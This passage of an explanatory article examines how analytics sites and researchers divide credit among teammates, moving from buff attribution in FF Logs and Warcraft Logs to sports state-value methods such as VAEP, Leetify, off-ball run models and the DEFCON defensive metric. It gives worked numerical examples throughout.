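3. Adding up the steps from 0 to 1 gives buff i a total of B × (M − 1) × log(mᵢ) / log(M).
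4. B × (M − 1) equals N − N/M, which is L. The credit is therefore L × log(mᵢ) / log(M), as in the log rule.

The result depends on how the buffs are assumed to grow. Halfway through this process, Mary's 10% buff stands at 4.88% and Alice's 20% buff at 9.54%, because each buff multiplies the damage by the same factor in the first half as in the second. If the percentages grew evenly, reaching 5% and 10% at the halfway point, the method would give Mary 11 points and Alice 21, which is exactly the Shapley split. No buff grows gradually in the real fight, so the choice between the two paths is a convention. FF Logs' argument for the log scale is that it treats combined buffs consistently.

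### Critical hits

A critical hit is an attack that, by chance, deals much more damage than usual. A buff such as Devilment raises the chance of one, and when a critical hit lands, nobody can tell whether it would have been critical without the buff. FF Logs divides the extra damage according to how much of the chance each source supplied.

Suppose Bob has a 20% chance of a critical hit and Mary's buff raises it to 40%. With the site's 2019 formula, his critical hits deal 1.55 times normal damage, so a 100-point hit gains 55 points. Mary gets credit for half of that gain, or 27.5 points, because her buff supplied half of the critical chance. She gets no credit for hits that aren't critical, so her expected credit is 40% × 27.5 = 11 points per hit. This equals the damage her buff adds on average, because 20 more hits in every hundred deal an extra 55 points. Her credit for a single hit depends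 mostly on luck, but over a long fight her average comes close to 11.

The game also has *direct hits*, which deal 25% more damage. A blow that is both a direct hit and a critical hit would deal 193.75 points. FF Logs divides the extra 93.75 by the log rule, assigning 62.1 to the critical hit and 31.6 to the direct hit, and then gives Mary half of the critical part. If the direct hit came from Bob's own chance, he keeps all 31.6 points. That includes 6.6 of the 13.75 points that needed both effects, so in this case the site does credit Bob with some of the joint output.

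FF Logs has to estimate the credit for poisons and other effects that deal damage over time. It simulates their separate pulses and treats each one as partly critical. The 2019 formula for these pulses appears to give buffers too much credit. If Bob makes no direct hits and a normal pulse deals 100 points, Mary's buff raises the average pulse from 111 to 122. She should get 11 points, but the formula gives her 31 because it counts all the damage of a critical pulse instead of only the extra damage. FF Logs revised its rDPS calculations for Endwalker, so the 2019 figures are a guide to the method but not to the numbers on the site today. FF Logs' *Whats New in Endwalker* refers readers to a document by a contributor named joncho that covers both versions.

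### The Augmentation Evoker in Warcraft Logs

Warcraft Logs makes a similar correction for the Augmentation Evoker, but with more data from the game. Blizzard added entries to the combat log, the file where the game records events, that identify the damage due to the Evoker's buffs. Warcraft Logs subtracts this damage from the allies and adds it to the Evoker, so its default table resembles rDPS. The site also shows how much each ally contributed to each of the Evoker's abilities. This works for Ebon Might, which raises allies' main attribute, and Prescience, which raises their chance of a critical hit, but not for Motes, an ability whose effect the site says "cannot be quantified".

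FF Logs credits external buffs from any job, whereas Blizzard decides which buffs are credited in *World of Warcraft*. In his interview with Warcraft Logs, the designer Graham Berger distinguished the Evoker's buffs from Chaos Brand and Mystic Touch, which other classes bring to a group. He called the latter two a "perk" because Blizzard does not reduce those classes' damage to offset them, as it does with the Evoker. This is a reasonable way to compare specialisations that Blizzard has balanced against one another. But a raid without Mystic Touch would deal less damage, and the table does not show who supplied the difference. An Evoker and a player who brings Mystic Touch could add the same amount of damage through their buffs, and only the Evoker would get credit for it.

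Even for the Evoker, the entries were incomplete at launch. Squishei (2023), in *How to Evaluate Augmentation Evokers DPS on Warcraft Logs*, reported that the log did not correctly credit extra healing, damage by allies' pets, or spells that store up damage and release it later. An Evoker who strengthened a Demonology Warlock, which fights through summoned demons, therefore got too little credit and the Warlock too much. In other cases, the Evoker reportedly got too much credit. Players commenting on Wowhead complained that Prescience was credited with a Frost Mage's critical hits that were certain to happen without it, and sometimes with all of a hit's damage.

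Blizzard had fixed most of the major launch problems by patch 10.1.7, according to Jereico (2023) in *Where Does Augmentation Evoker Stand in Season 3?*. Then patch 10.2, in November 2023, changed many classes and introduced new errors. Some repairs required Blizzard to redesign older parts of the game, such as how hunters' pets gain strength. Xepheris, a developer at Warcraft Logs, kept a long public list of known errors. By December, Jereico considered the rankings of little use for judging an Evoker's true contribution, and suggested comparing the raid's total damage between attempts or checking how long the buffs had stayed active. The total is safer because reattribution only moves damage between players, so mistakes in it don't change the total, although this also means the total can't reveal them.

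A player explained in the forum thread *Augmentation evoker damage* that the extra entries were in the log file but not in the data available to meters during play. According to Squishei, this was deliberate, because Blizzard wanted Evokers to see their allies' bars grow while their own stayed small. Details, a popular add-on, tried to estimate the missing damage, but in 2024 Icy Veins' *Augmentation Evoker Frequently Asked Questions* called the estimate extremely inaccurate and recommended the logs.

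The game's own damage meter has not solved this problem. Blizzard promised that the meter in *Midnight* would be more accurate in some situations because the company's servers would do the tracking. But Blizzard Watch's list of the meter's categories includes damage done, damage taken, healing and interrupts, and has no category for damage that a player's buffs add to allies' attacks. CurseForge's *DPS Report*, an add-on built on the same data, doesn't list one either. Hazzikostas's promise to correct the meter suggests that Blizzard no longer wants the small bar. Players can still record the separate combat log and upload it to Warcraft Logs.

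### Why faster attacks are hard to credit

*Haste* makes a character act faster. Berger's team tried haste buffs for the Evoker, partly because players notice them more than other bonuses. The team dropped them for several reasons, including the lack of a good way to attribute the damage. Berger called the calculation relatively straightforward for a percentage damage bonus but "incredibly challenging" for haste.

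A 10% damage bonus enlarges a hit that Bob would have landed anyway, so an analyst can divide the damage by 1.1 to get the original amount. Haste makes him hit more often. Suppose Bob hits for 100 points every two seconds. He lands 30 hits in a minute, or 33 with 10% haste. The buff has added 300 points, but the log contains 33 ordinary hits of 100 points, and no particular three of them are the extra ones.

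Treating haste as a 10% damage bonus and applying the log rule gives the right answer here only because Bob's attacks are all alike and nothing else limits them. If each attack used energy that recovered at a fixed rate, he might still make only 30 attacks, and the buff would have added nothing. If the extra speed let him finish a 1,000-point spell just before the monster died, it might have added far more than 300. Bob might also have chosen different attacks without the haste. To credit it properly, an analyst would need to simulate how he would have played the whole fight without it, and the result would depend on assumptions about his choices.

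### When the score depends on other people's skill

A common objection to crediting buffs is that a supporter's score then depends on how much damage their allies deal. If Bob's unboosted blow deals 100 damage, a 10% bonus from Mary earns her 10 points, but if he plays badly and deals 60, she earns only 6. Archon accepts that some of a Dancer's rDPS is outside the Dancer's control, and recommends nDPS to players who want to know how well they carried out their own attacks. But nDPS avoids the problem by ignoring buffs, and using them skilfully is a large part of what a supporter does.

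Equipment has the same effect as skill. Jereico points out that an Evoker's buffs grow with both the Evoker's equipment and the ally's. When Blizzard weakens a specialisation that Evokers often support, the Evokers' output falls too. He estimated that one round of changes to other classes would alter top Evokers' results by 2–3%, although Blizzard had not changed the Evoker itself. The top three guilds in the race to finish the new raid in late 2023 each brought two Evokers to every fight. Jereico inferred that an Evoker could match the best damage dealers when strengthening the four best allies, but not when only the next four were left.

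Berger defended the dependence on allies as part of the appeal, because an Evoker who knows what allies are about to do should get more from the buffs, and allies who know what they are receiving should use it better. Supporters have some control, though how much it matters depends on the game's rules. Since the Midnight expansion, Ebon Might has reached every damage dealer in range, so Evokers no longer choose its targets. They still choose targets for Prescience, and Icy Veins' *Augmentation Evoker DPS Guide*, last updated in October 2026, estimates that good choices raise their damage by about 3–5% over automatic targeting. It also says that an Evoker's output falls slightly among weaker teammates but remains competitive with theirs. If so, comparing Evokers with their own group is fairer than comparing them with Evokers in other groups.

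Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the score is for. The lower figure for Mary is a correct account of the damage in one fight, since her buff did add less, but it is a misleading measure of her skill. A better test of skill would compare her choice with the best one available. Suppose she can strengthen an ally who hits for 100 or one who hits for 50, and she chooses the weaker. She earns 5 points where 10 were possible. In another group, her allies hit for 40 and 30, and she chooses the stronger, earning all 4 possible points. Her rDPS is higher in the first fight, even though she chose better in the second.

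The player receiving a buff has the opposite complaint, that rDPS gives no credit for timing attacks to use it. Suppose Bob and a rival, Carl, each deal 100 points a minute without help, and Mary's 10% buff lasts for only part of that minute. Bob saves his strongest attacks and deals 80 of his points while the buff is active, while Carl deals 20. The team gets 108 points with Bob and 102 with Carl. rDPS gives both men 100 and credits the rest to Mary, even though she did the same thing each time. If the buff is party-wide, aDPS gives Bob 108 and Carl 102 but gives Mary nothing for the buff.

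A group deciding whom to bring can swap one member and compare the party's total damage, without dividing that damage among the players. Apollo van Waddleburg (2026), in *Patch 7.5 Simulation Results (BIS)*, did this for *Final Fantasy XIV* by simulating full parties against a stationary target for twelve and a half minutes, with 10,000 runs for each line-up. In a party with many buffs, replacing a Bard with a Machinist, which has no party buffs, lowered the total by about 3,000 damage per second. In a party with few buffs, the difference was about 1,200. The Black Mage, which also has no party buffs, was clearly the best spellcaster in the party with few buffs, but the spellcasters were close together in the parties with many.

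These are replacement values, and they include both the buffs a job gives and its ability to use other jobs' buffs. They describe jobs played by experts and do not measure what a particular player did in a particular fight. Van Waddleburg warns that the simulations favour parties built around buffs, because most real groups do not coordinate their attacks with the buffs, and asks readers not to use the results to exclude jobs from public groups.

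## How are assists and off-ball help valued?

Sports analysts estimate the *state value*, the chance of scoring or winning from the present situation, and credit each event with the change it makes in that chance. They rely on estimates because no rule fixes how much a pass adds to an attack, whereas a buff can be credited from a combat log because the game's rules fix how much damage it adds.

Suppose a soccer team has a 2% chance of scoring from an attack. Mary passes to Alice, who dribbles into a crowd but then finds Bob in front of the goal, and Bob scores:

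| Event | Chance of scoring afterwards | Credit in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the attack | 2% | |
| Mary passes to Alice | 6% | +4 |
| Alice dribbles into a crowd | 5% | −1 |
| Alice passes to Bob | 30% | +25 |
| Bob scores | 100% | +70 |

Bob, Alice and Mary all get credit here, although a score sheet would list only Bob's goal and Alice's assist. Alice gets 25 points for her pass whether or not Bob scores, and Bob loses 30 points if he misses.

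The credits sum to 98, the final value minus the initial one. The sum always equals this difference because each value in between is added once and subtracted once: (6 − 2) + (5 − 6) + (30 − 5) + (100 − 30) = 100 − 2. The estimates in between affect only how the credit is divided. If another model estimated the team's chance after Alice's pass at 40% instead of 30%, 10 points would move from Bob to Alice.

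This is the same arithmetic as one row in the Shapley value's table of joining orders. Event crediting uses only the order that occurred, which is reasonable here because Bob couldn't shoot until he had the ball.

### From possessions to single actions

The method developed in basketball. *A Multiresolution Stochastic Process Model for Predicting Basketball Possession Outcomes* (Cervone, D'Amour and colleagues, 2014) defined *expected possession value* as the number of points a team can expect from a possession, given everything that has happened in it so far. *A framework for the fine-grained evaluation … of soccer possessions* (Fernández, Bornn and Cervone, 2020) built a soccer version from the likelihood that a team will score or concede the next goal.

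These models need tracking data, which record every player's position many times a second. Decroos, Bransen and colleagues (2018), in *Actions Speak Louder than Goals*, wanted a method that would work with the cheaper lists of passes, shots and tackles that most leagues have. Their method is VAEP (Valuing Actions by Estimating Probabilities):

value of an action = change in the team's chance of scoring − change in its chance of conceding

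The chances of scoring and conceding both cover the next ten actions. A risky pass that raises the chance of scoring from 2% to 5%, and the chance of conceding from 1% to 2%, is worth 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02 goals. A player's VAEP rating is the sum of these values per 90 minutes. VAEP is still in use. *A Universal Dense Football Event Representation Based on TabTransformer* (2026) uses it to test a new model of soccer data.

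VAEP estimates the chances of scoring and conceding from the time, the score and the last three actions on the ball. It doesn't use the other players' positions, and it credits only the player who acted. If Bob makes a clever run that lets Alice pass to him, Alice gets the whole value of the pass.

### How Leetify divides a kill

*Counter-Strike* is a shooting game in which two teams of five play a series of short rounds, and a player who dies is out until the next round. Several players often contribute to one kill, so a measure has to divide a single change in state value among them. Leetify, a website that analyses players' matches, estimates each team's chance of winning the round from its equipment and the number of players alive, using results from professional matches. When a kill raises a team's chance, Leetify divides the increase as follows:

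- 35% to the player who made the kill
- 30% to everyone who damaged the victim, according to how much damage they dealt
- 20% to a teammate whose death the kill avenged
- 15% to whoever blinded the victim with a flash grenade

If nobody filled one of these roles, the remaining shares grow proportionally to add up to 100%. With only a killer and damage dealers, the killer's share rises from 35% to 54% and the damage dealers' share from 30% to 46%.

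Suppose a kill raises the team's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Bob fired the fatal shot and dealt 60% of the damage, and Alice dealt the other 40%.

| Player | With all four roles filled | With only killer and damage |
|---|---|---|
| Bob (killer, 60% of the damage) | 3.5 + 1.8 = 5.3 | 5.4 + 2.8 = 8.2 |
| Alice (40% of the damage) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Dan (avenged by the kill) | 2.0 | – |
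| Mary (blinded the victim) | 1.5 | – |
| Victim | −10 | −10 |

Leetify shares the gain from a kill but assigns the whole loss to the victim. Its rating is zero-sum, so one team must lose whatever the other gains, but teammates could still share that loss. Leetify does this when a round ends with players alive on both sides, dividing the loss equally among the losing team's survivors.

This asymmetry penalizes players who enter a fight first. Suppose an opponent kills Dan, which costs his team 10 points, and Bob then kills that opponent and wins the 10 points back without other help. Dan gets 2.4 of those points for being avenged, so he finishes at −7.6 and Bob at +7.6. The team is back where it started, but the two teammates are about 15 points apart, even though Bob may have won his fight only because the opponent was aiming at Dan.

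When kills come close together, Leetify also has to decide how much their order matters. Suppose three players face four, and the smaller team's chance of winning is 35%. It would be 52% at three against three, 18% at two against four and 30% at two against three. Bob, on the smaller team, kills an opponent, and elsewhere on the map another opponent kills his teammate Dan. Their team's chance falls by 5 points in either order. If Bob's kill came first, it raised the chance by 17 points and Dan's death lowered it by 22. If Dan died first, his death lowered it by 17 points and Bob's kill raised it by 12.

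When two kills are simultaneous, Leetify calculates their values in both possible orders and averages the results, giving 14.5 points for Bob's kill and −19.5 for Dan's death. These averages are the Shapley values of the two kills. As the time between the kills grows, Leetify gives more weight to the actual order, and after four seconds it uses only that order.

### Fixed shares and measured effects

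Leetify gives a flash grenade the same 15% whether the flash decided the fight or hardly mattered. Suppose Bob meets an opponent in an even duel, where winning would raise the team's chance by 10 points and losing would lower it by 10. On average the duel changes nothing. Mary then blinds the opponent, which raises Bob's chance of winning the duel to 80%, so the average change becomes 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. A state value that took blindness into account would credit Mary with those 6 points, and Bob with the other 4 if he won. Under Leetify's rule, with Bob dealing all the damage, Mary gets 1.9 and Bob 8.1.

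If Bob had crept up behind the opponent and already had a 95% chance, a flash that raised it to 97% would be worth only 0.4 points, but Mary would still get 1.9 points.

Leetify deliberately leaves skill and position out of its state value. In an older account of the rating, Leetify argues that if the model predicted that the star player s1mple would win when outnumbered, he would get no reward for doing so. This is a good reason to leave out skill, since the rating is supposed to show who does better than an average player would. The argument is weaker for position, because a model that included position could reward a player as soon as they reached a good one. Leetify would miss that reward only because it gives no credit except at kills and the ends of rounds.

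rdy.gg's *Duel Swing* describes a measure that does use position, along with health, weapons and whether each player can see. The winner of a gunfight gets the probability that the opponent would have won. In the duel above, Bob would get 50 points without the flash and 20 with it, but the other 30 would not go to Mary, because grenades don't count. Duel Swing therefore resembles nDPS, which removes allies' help from the recipient without crediting the allies. This suits its purpose, which is to measure how well a player shoots.

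### When the shares change

HLTV, a news and statistics site for professional *Counter-Strike*, added a measure called Round Swing to its player rating on 20 August 2025. According to the release notes in Liquipedia's *HLTV*, Round Swing compares a team's chance of winning before and after each kill, given the map, the side and both teams' equipment. It divides the change according to the final shot, the damage, flash assists and whether the kill avenged a teammate.

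Ten weeks later, HLTV changed the weights. Round Swing fell from 40% to 33% of the overall rating, and kills rose from 12% to 25%, according to Dust2.us' *HLTV releases update for Rating 3.0*. Within Round Swing, however, damage gained weight and the final shot lost some. Dust2.in's *HLTV adjusts rating 3.0* reports that HLTV also recalculated older matches before its annual awards, which changed players' ratings for those matches. HLTV wanted a better balance between kills and wider influence, which is a judgement about what deserves reward rather than a correction of a measurement.

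The two sites also treat defusing the bomb differently. Leetify gives the defuser no extra credit, because a teammate may have stood guard. It divides the remaining points according to how long each defender survived after the bomb was planted. HLTV's revised formula counts defusing as a contribution to the end of a round. Both rules are defensible, and match results cannot show which is right, because the defusal and the protection produced the win together.

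Designers can even adjust the state values to change how much credit players get. Leetify (2026) altered its win rates in February 2026, after users complained that the rating "only cares about whether you win your clutches". In a *clutch*, one player is left alone against one or more opponents. When a lone player facing two opponents killed one of them, the old model gave the remaining opponent a 66% chance of winning the duel that followed, if both teams were fully equipped. The lone player had a 34% chance, and so gained 66 points by winning. Leetify brought the two players' chances closer together, which lowered the reward for the last kill by about 5% on average. The new win rates still come from real rounds, but Leetify's stated reason for the change was user feedback rather than better predictions.

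Because the credits must sum to the final value minus the initial one, a smaller reward for the last kill means a larger one for the kill before it. Suppose a lone player has a 15% chance of winning against two opponents. Under the old value, that chance rises to 34% after the first kill, so the two kills are worth 19 and 66 points. If the 34% is raised to 40%, they are worth 25 and 60, still 85 in total. A player who makes both kills without help would therefore gain as much as before, unless Leetify also changed the 15%. However, the new value changes how much each victim loses and how much credit goes to teammates who helped with only one of the kills.

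The NBA, the American professional basketball league, uses a Leverage Score that compares what happened with the opposite outcome, as Amazon Web Services explains in *How the NBA and AWS built an AI system …* (2026). If a basket raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, and a miss would have lowered it to 48%, the basket earns 12 percentage points instead of 10. This shows how much depended on the shot, but the credits don't add up to the change in the team's chance of winning.

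Leverage Score divides the 12 points partly by the difficulty of the shot, giving the shooter more for a hard shot and the player who created the opportunity more for an open one. This comes closer to measuring the assist than a fixed 15% would, because how open the shot was is evidence of what the creator achieved. However, all ten players on the court get some share, and the league sets the rules for allocating it.

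### Help that leaves no event

Game records include passes and flash grenades, but a soccer run that draws a defender away from a teammate leaves no event to credit. A soccer player is without the ball for about 87 of the 90 minutes, according to *Evaluation of creating scoring opportunities for teammates in soccer via trajectory prediction* (Teranishi, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2022).

One could still treat the run as an event. *Is it worth the effort?* (2022) credits fast runs with the value they add to the team's possession, controlling for angle and distance. But if Alice plays a brilliant pass while Mary is running, comparing the possession's value before and after the run also credits Mary for the pass. Isolating Mary's contribution requires estimating the possession's value at the same moment if she had run differently.

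Teranishi and colleagues estimate this by simulation, working backwards from a shot:

1. They calculate the shooter's scoring opportunity from the actual positions of the players. For each point on the pitch, they multiply the chance that the ball goes there next, the chance that the attacking team controls it and the chance of scoring from there, and then add up the results.
2. A neural network predicts how three players would have moved over the last four seconds: the attacker under evaluation, that attacker's nearest defender and the shooter's nearest defender.
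3. They calculate the shooter's opportunity again with the predicted positions.
4. The attacker's credit is the actual opportunity minus the predicted one.

If Mary pulls a defender out of Bob's way and raises his chance of scoring from the predicted 8% to 12%, she gets 4 points. Bob's shooting skill does not affect her credit.

The data came from all 34 league matches that the Japanese club Yokohama F. Marinos played in 2019. The researchers trained the network on the opponents' attacks, so that its predictions would represent a league-average player, and then evaluated 412 of Yokohama's shots. Among the 15 players with enough data, average credit had a correlation of 0.45 with salary. Neither goals nor an existing measure of a player's own scoring opportunities correlated significantly with salary. Two players with high credit and low salaries won awards that season, and the club raised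 their pay sharply for the next season.

This is weak evidence that the measure works. The reported p-value of 0.046 matches a one-sided test for 15 players, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.09. Salary also reflects age, reputation and the date of the contract. Teranishi and colleagues also compared the credits with experts' match ratings. They found a strong correlation for Teruhito Nakagawa, the league's most valuable player, but no significant correlation for the six other players they examined.

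The study also sets negative credits to zero, because many of them arose when the simulation had put the shooter's defender in a poor position. Discarding only the negative errors biases credits upward. A player whose runs are exactly average, but whose estimates are +2 half the time and −2 the other half, would average +1 instead of 0. Since every sequence in the study ends in a shot, a good run that the player with the ball failed to notice earns no credit.

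### When to start running

Iwashita, Ding and Fujii (2025), in *Evaluating Movement Initiation Timing in Ultimate Frisbee via Temporal Counterfactuals*, evaluate only the timing of a receiver's run. In ultimate frisbee the player holding the disc may not run with it, so the attack depends on teammates' runs. They take a receiver's actual run and start it up to 15 frames, or one second, earlier or later. They shift the receiver's defender as well and leave everyone else's movement unchanged. For each version they estimate how well the receiver controls the space where a catch is possible, allowing for the length of the throw and the defender blocking it. The score is the value of the actual run minus the value of the best shifted one.

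Changing only the timing makes the result easy to explain to a player: "start half a second earlier". But the score measures a missed opportunity rather than help given. It compares the actual run with 30 alternatives. If all the starting times were equally good and the estimates differed only by chance, the actual run would come first about once in 31 times, so most players would appear to have started at the wrong moment.

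The researchers filmed a university team's practice with a drone and analysed 310 runs. The values of space were higher when the receiver was the likely target of a throw, which supports that part of the method. The timing result is harder to interpret because the more skilled players' starting times varied more widely around the supposed best time. Iwashita and colleagues consider this spread reasonable, but it could also mean that good players respond to things missing from the model, such as whether the thrower is looking at them.

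### Gravity

Basketball commentators use *gravity* to mean a player's ability to attract defenders and so leave teammates open. The NBA introduced a statistic for it in late 2025, and the WNBA, the women's league, followed in 2026. The WNBA's *Player Gravity* defines it as how much a player draws defenders in beyond what the spacing of the players on the floor predicts, with separate figures for when the player has the ball and when they don't.

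Gravity captures help that assists miss, but it measures defensive attention rather than points. If Mary draws a second defender while Bob stands unmarked under the basket, she may have created an easy shot. The same attention is worth much less if the teammate left open is a poor shooter far from the basket. To turn gravity into credit, an analyst would have to estimate how much the defender's movement raised the team's chance of scoring.

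The published evidence for the measure is thin. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025-NBA Inside The Game, Powered by AWS*, a machine-written summary of a talk by the measure's developers, presents Stephen Curry's first place as validation. But Awful Announcing, a site that covers sports media, reports that the metric "was basically made to quantify his value". A low ranking for Curry would cast doubt on a gravity measure, but his first place doesn't show that it ranks other players correctly.

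### The reference run decides the credit

Gravity and both studies of runs compare what a player did with a hypothetical alternative, and critics can object that the choice of alternative determines the result. Mary's run gave Bob a 12% chance of scoring. If an average attacker's run would have given him 8%, she earns 4 percentage points against that average. If standing still would have given him 6%, she earns 6 against standing still, and if the best available run would have given him 15%, she earns −3 against that run. The same choice arises when valuing defenders. *A Machine Learning Framework for Off Ball Defensive Role and Performance Evaluation in Football* (2026) compares them with strict marking rather than with the best possible position.

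Every baseline involves such a choice, but a predicted run is also impossible to check. Teranishi and colleagues treat the distance between predicted and actual positions as error when they test their network (about 0.6 metres after four seconds), but as the player's contribution when they score a run. They acknowledge that a perfect prediction would give everyone zero credit. They also suggest that with more data they could train the network on the team under evaluation. A network that had learned Mary's habits would predict the good runs she makes regularly, so she would lose credit for them.

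Averaging predictions can also produce a path that almost nobody would run. If attackers in Mary's position run left half the time and right half the time, the average path goes straight ahead. Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Monte Carlo Pass Search*, point out that Teranishi and colleagues typically rely on one such "average" prediction. In their own study of passes, Kang and Narasimhan simulate 256 small variations of each kick and 256 larger ones that represent other options. They report how far the actual pass exceeds the average of each set, and what proportion of the set it equals or beats. If a pass beats most of the small variations but few of the larger ones, the player kicked it well but chose a poor option.

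*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) avoids using a single reference by ranking the directions in which a player could move. An earlier kind of model almost always rated running forward best, while the new one sometimes gives a higher rating to a supporting run that offers the player on the ball a safer pass. The evidence for this consists of selected examples. Applied to Mary's run, either approach would replace the single figure of 4 points with a comparison against many runs, and a coach could see whether she still earns credit when the reference changes.

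## How can a player be credited for what the opponents did not do?

Successful defending often leaves nothing for analysts to examine, whereas even an unrecorded run leaves a shot. Online games are the easiest place to start, because their rules determine what an attack would have done without any defending. In *Final Fantasy XIV*, as Meru explains in *Overview of FFLogs Mitigation in FFXIV*, percentage reductions in damage combine by multiplication. A character under reductions of 20%, 30%, 10% and 10% takes about 45% of the damage, so together they prevent about 55%, not the 70% they add up to. The game then subtracts shields, which absorb a set number of points.

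Suppose a monster hits Bob for 1,000 points while Mary's magic reduces the damage by 10% and Alice's by 20%. Bob takes 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 720 points, so Mary and Alice together prevent 280. Mary's reduction prevents 100 points if applied first, but only 80 if applied after Alice's has cut the damage to 800. Alice's prevents 200 if applied first and 180 if applied after Mary's. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, which credits Mary with 90 points and Alice with 190.

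Their marginal contributions are 80 and 180, which sum to 260. This is 20 less than the total damage prevented, because each reduction leaves less damage for the other to prevent, whereas Bob's damage bonuses increased each other's effect.

A protection that appears in a game's log may have prevented no damage. Like a damage buff, it has to be active when the game calculates the damage, slightly before the character loses any health. Icy Veins' *Overview of FFLogs Death Information in FFXIV* describes a spellcaster who died from full health with five protections listed beside the fatal blow. Three had started in time, but the other two, a 10% reduction and a large shield, began in the second or so between the calculation and the loss of health. Those two would have saved the player if they had started earlier, and a count of protections given would include them even though they came too late.

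### Points prevented and deaths prevented

Knowing how many points Mary and Alice prevented does not settle who saved Bob's life. That depends on how much health he had when the 1,000-point blow landed:

| Bob's health | What keeps him alive | Mary's share of the rescue | Alice's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | He needs no help | 0 | 0 |
| 950 | Either reduction is enough | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 850 | Alice's is enough, Mary's is not | 0 | 1 |
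| 750 | Only the two together | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 700 | Not even the two together | 0 | 0 |

The shares are Shapley values for a game in which a group scores 1 if its help saves Bob. Mary prevents 90 points of damage and Alice prevents 190 in every row, but their shares change with Bob's health. Alice gets all the credit for the rescue when Bob has 850 health, and they split it equally when he has 750. Neither gets credit when he has 700, because he is not rescued.

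Real fights have the same thresholds. Icy Veins also analyses a tank's death from a blow that exceeded its remaining health by 10,136 points. The tank would still have died with another 10,000 points of protection but would have survived with another 10,200.

The two measures agree more closely when calculated before the blow than after it. If Bob's health were equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1,000, the two reductions together would give him a 28% chance of surviving. The same averaging would credit Mary with 9 percentage points of that chance and Alice with 19, which is the same ratio as the 90 and 190 points they prevented. Points prevented are therefore a reasonable measure of protection when nobody can tell in advance which blow will matter, but a poor explanation of why Bob survived a particular one.

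### The deterrence problem

Both measures assume that the monster attacks. Human opponents can see the defence and decide not to attack. The "MIT" column on the scoreboard of *Overwatch 2*, a team shooting game, tracks the damage a player has prevented with various abilities, according to Den of Geek's *Overwatch 2 Stats Explained*. Suppose Alice blocks a doorway with a shield. If the opponents fire into it, she might prevent 500 points of damage. If they see the shield and turn back, there is no damage for her to prevent, although she has protected her team at least as well.

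The better a defender is at discouraging attempts, the fewer attempts there are to count. This deterrence problem affects the usual defensive statistics in soccer. Virgil van Dijk was widely praised for his defending and came second in the 2019 Ballon d'Or, men's soccer's top individual award. Yet *Blame is easier than praise* (Bischofberger, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that his tackles, interceptions and blocks that season were in the 11th, 19th and 11th percentiles. Deterrence could explain these low counts, but so could possession, since defenders have less to do when their team usually has the ball, and the counts can't separate the two effects.

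### DEFCON

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Better Prevent than Tackle*, try to credit soccer defenders for everything the attackers do, including passes that no defender touches. Their method, DEFCON (DEFensive CONtribution evaluator), starts from the attackers' state value, here their chance of scoring within the next ten events minus their chance of conceding. It then has three steps:

1. Subtract the attackers' state value after each pass, dribble or shot from the value before it. A fall is credit for the defending team, and a rise is a penalty.
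2. Estimate each defender's *responsibility* for the action. This is the chance that, if the action failed, this defender would be the one to win the ball. The responsibilities sum to 1.
3. Divide the credit or penalty according to what happened.

For passes and dribbles, the rules in the third step are:

| What happened | Category | Who gets the credit or penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A defender won the ball | Intercept and disturb | The defender who won it gets a fraction p, the pass's estimated chance of success. All defenders share the rest by responsibility |
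| The pass failed without a defensive action, for example by going out of play | Disturb | All defenders, by responsibility |
| The pass succeeded but the attackers' value fell | Deter | All defenders, by responsibility for the more dangerous options that the attackers passed up |
| The pass succeeded and the attackers' value rose | Concede | All defenders, by responsibility |
| A defender committed a foul | Concede | That defender alone |

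In an example from Kim and colleagues, the red team's state value was 0.0032 when blue defender number 9 intercepted a pass. Blue then had the ball and a state value of 0.0158, which is −0.0158 for red. The interception was therefore worth 0.0032 + 0.0158 = 0.0190 goals.

The pass had an estimated 54.8% chance of success, so p = 0.548. The reasoning behind the split is that the defenders' positions had already lowered this chance from 100% to 54.8%, and the interceptor then lowered it to zero. Number 9 gets 0.548 × 0.0190 = 0.0104 for the interception itself. All the defenders share the other 0.0086:

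- Number 9, with a responsibility of 0.210, gets another 0.0018, for a total of about 0.012.
- Number 5, with the highest responsibility at 0.467, gets 0.0040 without touching the ball.
- Number 15, with a responsibility of 0.168, gets 0.0014.

Their teammates share what is left. The paper prints the team's value as 0.190 in this calculation, but its results fit 0.0190.

The rule gives the interceptor more credit when the pass was more likely to succeed. If this pass had been 90% likely to succeed, number 9 would have got at least 90% of the credit, and if it had been almost certain to fail, almost all the credit would have gone to positioning. However, the rule attributes the whole predicted chance of failure to the defenders, even though a long pass can go astray with no opponent nearby. If this pass would have succeeded only 80% of the time on an empty pitch, the defenders' positions explain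 a fall from 80% to 54.8%, rather than from 100%.

Only 0.0032 of the 0.0190 was the value of red's attack. The other 0.0158 is the value of what blue could now do with the ball, so most of this "defensive" credit is for starting an attack.

### Credit for a harmless pass

The deter rule is DEFCON's answer to the deterrence problem. Suppose the attackers' state value is 0.025 and the player with the ball passes backwards, which lowers it to 0.015. The defending team gets 0.010. Two more dangerous passes were available, and a failed pass is worth nothing:

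| Option not taken | Value if it succeeds | Chance of success | Average value | Gap | Share of the 0.010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass to the striker | 0.10 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Pass to the winger | 0.05 | 60% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

DEFCON divides the credit between the options in proportion to the gap between an option's value if it succeeds and its average value. The gap is large when the pass would be dangerous and the defenders have made it unlikely to succeed. Each option's credit is shared among the defenders according to their responsibility for it. Suppose the pass to the striker has a credit of 0.008 and the pass to the winger 0.002. If Alice's responsibility is 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second, she gets 0.5 × 0.008 + 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0042, even though she would get no credit if only tackles and interceptions were counted.

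This solves only part of the problem, because DEFCON credits a defender for deterrence only when the attackers' value falls. Suppose a better defence had made both forward passes hopeless from the beginning, so that the attackers' value was already 0.015 before the backward pass. The pass wouldn't change the value, so nobody would earn credit for keeping it low. To reward the better defence, an analyst would have to compare the attackers' value with what an average defence would have allowed in the same situation.

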